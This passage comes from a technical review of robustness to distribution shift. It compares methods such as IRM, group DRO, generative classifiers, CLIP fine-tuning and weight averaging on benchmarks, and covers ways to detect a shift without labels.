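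IRM has two good defences. The nonlinear theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had also acknowledged, before these proofs, that they had no guarantee for nonlinear networks. They considered the number of environments in their linear theorem pessimistic, because two had often been enough in their experiments. They suggested that in those problems, only the stable features can have the same link to the label in both environments.

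That may be true of Colored MNIST, which has two training environments and only one spurious feature. It is much less plausible for medical images from three or four hospitals, which can differ in many ways, including scanners, patients and image processing.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Researchers proposed many other methods for new environments, but often tested them with different networks and datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. Its first version, from 2020, covered ERM and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times,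 which required training 45,900 networks.

Developers have to choose settings such as λ, which affect the result, without seeing the test environment. DomainBed compares three ways to choose them. The first measures accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and measures accuracy on it. The third, included as a reference, uses labelled images from the test environment, which would not be available in a real deployment.

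| Settings chosen on | ERM, average | IRM, average | Best method, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ERM also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and note that the same improvements might help other methods.

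The last column shows how much the choice of settings matters. IRM can learn the digits, but only when its settings are chosen using images from the test environment. Choosing them on held-out training images favours settings that make IRM behave like ERM, because using colour improves accuracy on those images. (These figures average over all three environments, each held out in turn, so they are not comparable with Arjovsky and colleagues' results.) JTT had the same problem on Waterbirds without group labels for validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its designers say how to choose its settings.

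In DomainBed, group DRO averaged 65.5% when the researchers chose settings on held-out training images, slightly below ERM. This does not contradict the Waterbirds results, because the groups in DomainBed are the training environments, so the method has no information about combinations such as water birds on land.

### Are the benchmarks to blame?

Some of these ties are weak evidence about the methods. In Rotated MNIST, where environments differ in the angle of the digits, all nine methods scored between 97.9% and 98.1% with settings chosen on held-out training images. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the datasets also show accuracy on the line, so a method that removed spurious features might gain nothing or even lose accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves asked whether a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, since developers could label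 a few cartoons instead.

Weak benchmarks are only part of the explanation. In Colored MNIST, the correlation between color and label reverses at test time, but IRM still tied with ERM when the researchers chose its settings on held-out training images. The obstacle on that dataset was the lack of suitable validation data.

A newer comparison leaves methods more room to improve. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ERM and eight recent methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings on the training environments. To estimate the achievable performance, they also trained a network on the target environment.

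| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is fair for sentiment but understates the gains of 5 points for kitchens and 8 for motors. But developers couldn't have known which method to choose. The best method for kitchens came last on motors, slightly below ERM, and picking the best of eight after the test exaggerates the benefit of using any one of them. ERM is also far below the achievable accuracy in the last column, so the small gains on sentiment and on the human, animal and cartoon videos are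 not explained by a lack of room for improvement.

ERM with careful tuning is therefore still the right baseline for a new environment. The evidence for group DRO is stronger, but it is for a narrower problem, where the groups are known and appear in the training data.

### Modelling the whole input

The classifiers above are discriminative: they estimate P(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, train generative classifiers instead. These estimate P(x|y), how likely an input is within each class, and choose a class by Bayes' rule:

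ŷ = argmax_y P(x|y) P(y)

Once a shortcut has brought the loss on most images close to zero, a discriminative network learns little more from them, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof. A generative model has to account for every pixel, including the bird's, so a good guess at the label does not bring its loss close to zero. Li and colleagues measured the influence of individual comments while training classifiers on CivilComments. Comments that fitted the spurious correlation soon lost their influence on the discriminative classifier, but their influence on the generative one stayed about as high as that of comments that didn't fit, and even rose slightly.

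For images, the classifier uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to a photograph, has the model remove the noise once for each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. For text, the classifier puts a marker for each class in turn before the text and chooses the class that makes the text most probable under a language model.

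Every classifier was trained from random parameters, and settings were chosen by in-distribution accuracy, without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for tissue slides, where it gives accuracy on slides from a new hospital. The satellite test images also come from later years than the training images.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
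| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest score on all five datasets, but it led class balancing on CelebA by only half a point. On CivilComments, its in-distribution accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, it was also more accurate in-distribution, and its results lay on the same line as the discriminative classifiers'. It had effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments.

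The comparison leaves out group DRO and networks pretrained on other images. A network pretrained on ImageNet reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds with group DRO, well above the 79.4% in this comparison. The results are therefore strong evidence about the training objective, but they don't show that generative classifiers are the best practical choice.

A control experiment on CivilComments supports Li and colleagues' explanation. They trained three language models of the same size and design. The first predicted only the label and scored 35.7% in the worst group. The second predicted the text and then the label, and scored 35.4%. The third predicted the label and then the text, and scored 61.4%. Modelling the text helped only when the model had to learn how the text depends on the class.

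Learning all the features doesn't mean giving them equal weight. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class. When features vary independently within each class, it gives each one a weight of

(difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

Suppose the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The spurious feature is exactly +1 or −1 and has the right sign 90% of the time. The core feature's weight is 2/0.0225 = 89 and the spurious feature's is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the core feature. If the core feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6. The classifier is then right only about 63% of the time when the spurious feature has the wrong sign, although the core feature alone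 would give 95%.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations with many additional noise features. At a standard deviation of 0.15, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression, a discriminative method, kept using it until it had thousands. At 0.6, logistic regression was more accurate on both ordinary and shifted data. Generative classifiers should therefore help most when the core feature varies little within each class. However, a diffusion model has to process many noisy copies of each image for every class, and Li and colleagues consider the amount of computation this currently takes impractical.

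### When two features coincide completely

Suppose that every water bird in the training set appears on water and every land bird on land. Group DRO then has no examples of water birds on land or land birds on water, and a first classifier that relies on the background makes no training mistakes for JTT to upweight. IRM cannot reject the background, because the background predicts the label perfectly in every training environment. A generative classifier may learn both the bird and the background, but the data contain no evidence about which to trust when they conflict.

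Unlabelled images from the new environment can help if they include some conflicts, such as gulls in forests. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several final classifiers, called heads. All the heads have to fit the labelled training images, but their answers on the unlabelled images should be as unrelated as possible. To achieve this, the training loss includes the mutual information between the answers a and b of each pair of heads:

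I(a; b) = Σ P(a, b) ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The sum is over all combinations of the heads' predictions. Suppose half the unlabelled birds are water birds, and the two backgrounds are equally common for each kind. If both heads use the background, they always agree, and the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If one uses the background and the other uses the bird, the mutual information is zero. Two heads that always disagree would also score 0.69, so the loss doesn't reward mere contradiction. But a head that labelled every unlabelled image a water bird would score zero, so another term keeps the proportions of each head's predictions close to the expected class proportions.

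The last step is to choose a head, which requires a few labels from the new environment. The most useful images to label are those on which the heads disagree. Suppose the bird head is right 90% of the time on any background. With two classes, exactly one head is right whenever the two disagree, and in this example it is the bird head 90% of the time. If developers label five such images and keep the head that is right more often, they choose the bird head about 99% of the time.

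The method fails if the unlabelled images have the same perfect correlation as the training set, since two heads that both fit the training data would then have to agree on the unlabelled images too. Real images also contain many more than two features, so one head might use the background and the other the brightness, with neither using the bird. The few labels can identify the best head, but they can't guarantee that any head uses the core feature.

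## Broad pretraining and fine-tuning

When two features coincide in a small training set, a larger collection may include images that show one without the other, such as gulls on roofs and in car parks. Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Developers usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which continues the training on the task's examples. Many of the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and later networks were pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images.

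### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts a text into an embedding of the same length. They train together on web images and their captions. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss for image i is

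ℓᵢ = −ln [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ) ]

The sum covers all the captions in a batch, and τ is a small constant. The loss is low when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. CLIP adds a corresponding loss for each caption.

To build a classifier, a developer writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a gull". The classifier chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task. A small difference in similarity can strongly favour one class. If the temperature τ is 0.01, similarities of 0.30 for "gull" and 0.25 for "sparrow" give odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favour of the gull.

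CLIP had high effective robustness: its accuracy on new kinds of image was far higher than the trend among ImageNet classifiers predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured the same effect in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on the LAION web collection. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 39.8 percentage points higher than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

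### Captions, variety or familiar test images

Researchers have proposed three explanations. Captions might teach more robust features than class labels do, web images might be more varied than ImageNet's, or some of them might closely resemble the test images.

The evidence is mostly against the first explanation. Fang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* that the robustness came from the training data. Shi and colleagues' ImageNet group included CLIP networks trained with captions made from the class names, and results for the whole group fell on one line.

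The importance of the training data also makes robustness harder to measure, because ImageNet is not in-distribution for a network trained on other images. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet networks with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC networks looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the baseline, but the ImageNet networks mostly looked more robust when the baseline was accuracy on a YFCC test set. A network tends to do worse on a test set drawn from another network's training data, which lowers the accuracy predicted for it on new images and makes its actual accuracy there look impressive.

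They therefore predicted accuracy on new images from both test sets:

logit(new accuracy) ≈ w₁ logit(accuracy 1) + w₂ logit(accuracy 2) + b

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 100% much as the probit does. These are the average gains over four sets of new images, in percentage points:

| Networks | Effective robustness, ImageNet test only | Effective robustness, both tests |
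|---|---|---|
| 13 trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 14 trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |

Adding a second predictor never worsens the fit to the original networks. But Shi and colleagues did not use OpenCLIP to fit the formula, so the fall in average prediction error for OpenCLIP from 22.6 to 2.6 points is good evidence that the improvement is real. On ImageNet-R, 7.5 points of the gain remained.

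CLIP is still just as accurate on new images, but these results mean that this accuracy is roughly what one would expect from its accuracy on both kinds of training data. They also do not show whether the accuracy comes from the variety of the training data or from test images that resemble that data, since a test set drawn from LAION may itself contain drawings and paintings.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) examined the third explanation. CLIP was more accurate on test images that closely resembled a pretraining image. But when they retrained CLIP without the closest matches, its accuracy fell on some tests and stayed high overall. Their 2025 follow-up found that pretraining images from the same domain as the test, such as sketches, substantially affected accuracy. The second and third explanations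 therefore overlap, because sketches are less of a shift for a model pretrained on a collection varied enough to include many of them.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Many robustness tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP network on the photographs and kept 45 classes in which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each class, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group.

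That network recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. All 21 CLIP networks in the main comparison were less accurate on the hard group, by 9.4 to 30.2 percentage points. The largest drop exaggerates the problem because it came from the network used to select the photographs. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was not used to select them, fell from 85.4% to 70.3%.

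ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP on a test selected for CLIP's errors. This shows that CLIP's advantage depends on the test, but because of how the test was selected, it does not show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general. The project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), summarises a theorem that helps explain the errors. It states that if captions naming an object correlate strongly enough with a background, CLIP learns to match the background to those captions.

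The background may not cause the whole drop, because a vulture in a tree may also be smaller or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method called OCCAM to isolate the object before classification, but the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two large CLIP networks hardly changed.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used explanation maps to sort the errors of a CLIP network. They clustered similar image patches, blocked one cluster at a time and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted caption fell. By this measure, the background drove 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. In most errors, the network confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

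However, the background could still change a close decision between two cats even when the map highlights the animal. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background. The same network's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it barely fell for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing can change more than the background, but the result suggests that backgrounds matter more than the maps indicate.

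Classifying by caption has its own problems. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious features better than linear classifiers did, but was worse at handling ambiguous words and text inside images. The caption "crane", for example, could refer to a bird or a machine.

### Questions about images

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, looked for spurious correlations in such models by starting from GPT-4o's mistakes:

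1. Collect the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images.
2. Have GPT-4o, and then people, pick out errors that a spurious feature could explain. An umbrella in a sunny photograph, for example, might lead to the answer "rainy". This left 194 questions.
3. Generate ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same.
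4. Keep a question if the feature lowers accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

The final benchmark has 124 questions with their original photographs, plus the generated images that contain the spurious feature. The researchers tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
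| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scored low on the original photographs because the questions were chosen from those it got wrong. The other models were not used to choose the questions but still did worse than guessing, so they seem to give many of the same wrong answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the 124 questions are about 0.2% of the original collection. The benchmark therefore shows that such failures exist across models, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

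Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images raised its accuracy on unfamiliar spurious correlations from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points. The researchers suggest that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene. It may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which was usually wrong in these training examples but is often right elsewhere.

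### Images that pretraining covered poorly

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., ICLR 2025) splits five DomainBed datasets by how well the pretrained network already matches each image to its label, measured by the cosine similarity between the image and a caption with the correct class name. It discards images scoring below 0.15, many of which have wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often contain the class name in writing. Of the remaining images, it counts those scoring at least 0.21 as well aligned and the others as poorly aligned.

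They then fine-tuned an OpenCLIP network (ViT-B/16) on some environments and tested it on another. These are average accuracies:

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Averaging weights during fine-tuning | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
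| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, the best single method overall, averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and also uses the text network during fine-tuning. Its accuracy is 27.6 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. Some of the poorly aligned images are harder to classify, since even a model trained on the test environment is less accurate on them. CLIPood is less accurate than that model by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 points on poorly aligned ones.

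Much of this shortfall comes from one dataset of camera-trap photographs. Without it, the two gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points. The pattern remains, but it is less uniform than it looks from the averages. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features rather than learning new ones that carry over to other environments. Alignment also predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than an image's similarity to its nearest pretraining image did.

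### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy in new environments from 71.5% to 65.5%. Almost all of the drop was on well-aligned images, which the pretrained network already classified accurately. On camera-trap photographs, which it classified poorly, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%.

Effective robustness can also disappear without a fall in out-of-distribution accuracy, if in-distribution accuracy rises enough. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracies during training. Networks pretrained on large datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it as training converged.

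One cause of the damage is that fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained output layer. Suppose a network outputs v × b, where b is the strength of a pretrained feature and v is its weight in the output layer. The correct output is 1. Separate parameters control b for photographs and b for sketches, and both values start at 1. The fine-tuning data contain only photographs.

If v starts at 0, training in small steps increases both v and the photographs' b until v is 0.79 and b is 1.27. Their product is then 1, so the output for the photographs is correct. The sketches still have b = 1, so their output is only 0.79. In a network with many features, such mismatches can change which class gets the highest score.

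*Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2021) proposed fitting the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first step sets v to 1 and leaves b unchanged. The error is then zero, so further training changes nothing, and the output is also correct for sketches. On the DomainBed datasets, however, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.8 points and still scored below the zero-shot network.

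### Averaging weights and limiting the update

A method called WiSE-FT averages each parameter's values before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than the original.

Shi and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning on CLIP networks that they had pretrained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness, calculated using both in-distribution test sets, averaged 4.7 points with WiSE-FT and 2.0 without it. They draw no firm conclusion because it is unclear what should count as an averaged network's training distribution. The accuracies of CLIPood and of weight averaging during fine-tuning are more direct evidence that averaging helps, although CLIPood also has other components.

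Restricting which directions an update can change is another option. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proposed a method in February 2026, called MARLA, that corrects a network's output layer after ordinary training. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on held-out training examples and record pᵢ, the probability it gives to the correct label of example i.
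2. Weight each example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)). If the constant γ is 4, an example with pᵢ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with pᵢ = 0.9.
3. Find the k directions in which the weighted examples' features vary most.
4. Train a correction to the class scores that can use only those k directions.

With 2,048 features, two classes and k = 10, the correction has 20 adjustable numbers, while retraining the whole output layer would adjust 4,096 weights. These are worst-group accuracies when developers have no group labels, even for choosing settings:

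| Dataset | ERM | Whole output layer | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 56.4% | 75.3% |

A freer update did worse, which suggests that the limit itself helps. On CheXpert, however, average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. The main experiments used ImageNet-pretrained image networks, a text network and networks for tabular records, so they do not show that the method preserves CLIP's robustness. Gourabathina and colleagues note that the method cannot recover a feature that the network does not encode. It can also fail if low confidence comes from wrong labels instead of a neglected group.

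### Irrelevant text that flips answers

Language models are also pretrained on broad data, and their average accuracy can hide large changes on individual inputs. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. They used ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) long. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it.

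Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, and the worst-tail fall is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. If 10 questions out of 100 lose 50 points and another 10 gain 50, average accuracy stays the same, instability is 10 points, and the worst-tail fall is 50 points.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail fall |
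|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests. Random variation between answers would produce some instability even without extra text, and picking the worst questions would exaggerate it. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect and subtracted it. Most averages changed little, but Gemini's rose by 8.5 points.

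The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so testing one model does little to predict which questions another will get wrong. These models used little or no reasoning before answering. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its worst-tail fall on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

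Made-up words have no known link to the answers, but grammar can become a spurious feature. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models on facts such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then tested the models with the usual pattern and with one from another subject area. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

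| Change to the wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |

Replacing key words with antonyms hardly affected the answers, but changing the sentence pattern cut accuracy to less than half of its level on the original wording. The model had therefore learned to rely on the pattern, though not on grammar alone, since it answered mostly incorrectly when given random words. Accuracy also fell by 41 to 51 points in the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters when the pattern changed, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop.

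The training data tied each pattern to one subject, so the experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, not how often they do. Shaib and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B on a sentiment task from its real training data. When words were replaced with synonyms, accuracy was 85% for patterns they classed as familiar and 48% for the others. However, they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that gets one wording right is more likely to get a close variant right, so some of the gap would appear even without a link between grammar and subject. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on.

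### Whether scale solves the problem or hides it

The CounterAnimal results can be used to compare the effects of larger networks, more data and better data. LAION-2B has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, while DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B but more carefully filtered. The networks in the table below range from ViT-B, the smallest, to ViT-bigG, the largest. The last column converts the drop in accuracy to probits, because the same shift usually lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when a network is more accurate.

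| Network and pretraining data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.40 |

More data of the same kind made almost no difference. From the smallest to the largest network trained on LAION-2B, the drop in accuracy nearly halved in percentage points but shrank by only about a quarter in probits. Higher accuracy alone would therefore produce much of the apparent gain in robustness from size. For a medium-sized network, filtering the data helped as much as switching to a far larger network trained on LAION-2B.

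Progress in language models is also uneven. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but irrelevant text did much less harm to GPT-5.5's worst-affected answers. For Gemma 4 12B, post-training raised accuracy on a related test from 58.5% to 78.5%, while the worst-tail drop grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The higher accuracy may explain part of that increase, because it leaves room for a larger drop.

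The evidence supports the optimistic view for common objects in familiar kinds of image, where larger networks and better data improve accuracy even on unusual backgrounds. The view that scale hides the problem has stronger support for specialised inputs. The pretrained network in Teterwak and colleagues' study averaged 97.0% on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but 33.2% on camera-trap photographs. Accuracy on the camera-trap photographs reached 92.4% when training included the test locations, so the images contained enough information to identify most of the animals.

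## Detecting and correcting failure without new labels

An operator who installs a classifier in a new place wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen, but often has no correct labels to check it against. If the classifier predicts which patients will die within 14 days, for example, the labels do not exist yet when it makes its predictions.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which have too many pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of summarising the images first. The best summary was the output of the classifier itself:

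1. Run the classifier on held-out source images and on the new images, and record the probability it gives to each of the K classes.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of probabilities, Z = max_z |F_source(z) − F_new(z)|.
3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. Dividing by K allows for the K chances of a false alarm.

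With α at 5%, this test detected 19% of the simulated shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000.

A test can detect a shift even when accuracy has not fallen. When the source images showed objects from one half-circle of angles and the new images from the other, the test detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST digits, because the training sixes lean slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new images that look least like the source and checking the classifier on those, which takes far fewer labels than a full test.

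The test also misses concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, for example when a hospital changes its definition of an abnormal X-ray.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An operator who runs an independent test every week at α = 5% has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Sequential methods control the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does this using estimated errors, since the true errors are unknown. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also aims to raise alarms only when performance has degraded too far.

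Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, proposed a monitor called D3M that looks for disagreement instead of unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input, and the monitor draws many alternative sets of answers from these ranges. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers. If that rate is unusually high compared with the rates on held-out source data, the monitor raises an alarm. These are its detection rates on data where accuracy is known to fall, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%:

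| New data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Class-probability test, 10 inputs | Class-probability test, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 16% | 87% |
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 images | 40% | 74% | 7% | 12% |
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 13% | 46% |

D3M's results on the heart records varied widely between runs, while a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones detected that shift 98% of the time with 50 records. The evidence for D3M is stronger when the shift is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict patient mortality using hospital records from before 2018, then monitored it on later ones. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods. But D3M relies on disagreement between plausible last layers, so it can miss a failure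 if they all depend on the same shortcut and make the same errors.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The classifier is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

A calibrated classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Its average confidence therefore equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate the accuracy without labels. Many networks are overconfident even on source data. Developers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant, chosen on held-out source examples, before converting them to probabilities.

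Calibration on the source does not guarantee calibration elsewhere. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared average confidence with true accuracy on many new datasets. They also tested their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points:

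| Shift | Average confidence | After temperature scaling | ATC, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, with new subtypes in each class | 35.7 | 26.1 | 11.4 |

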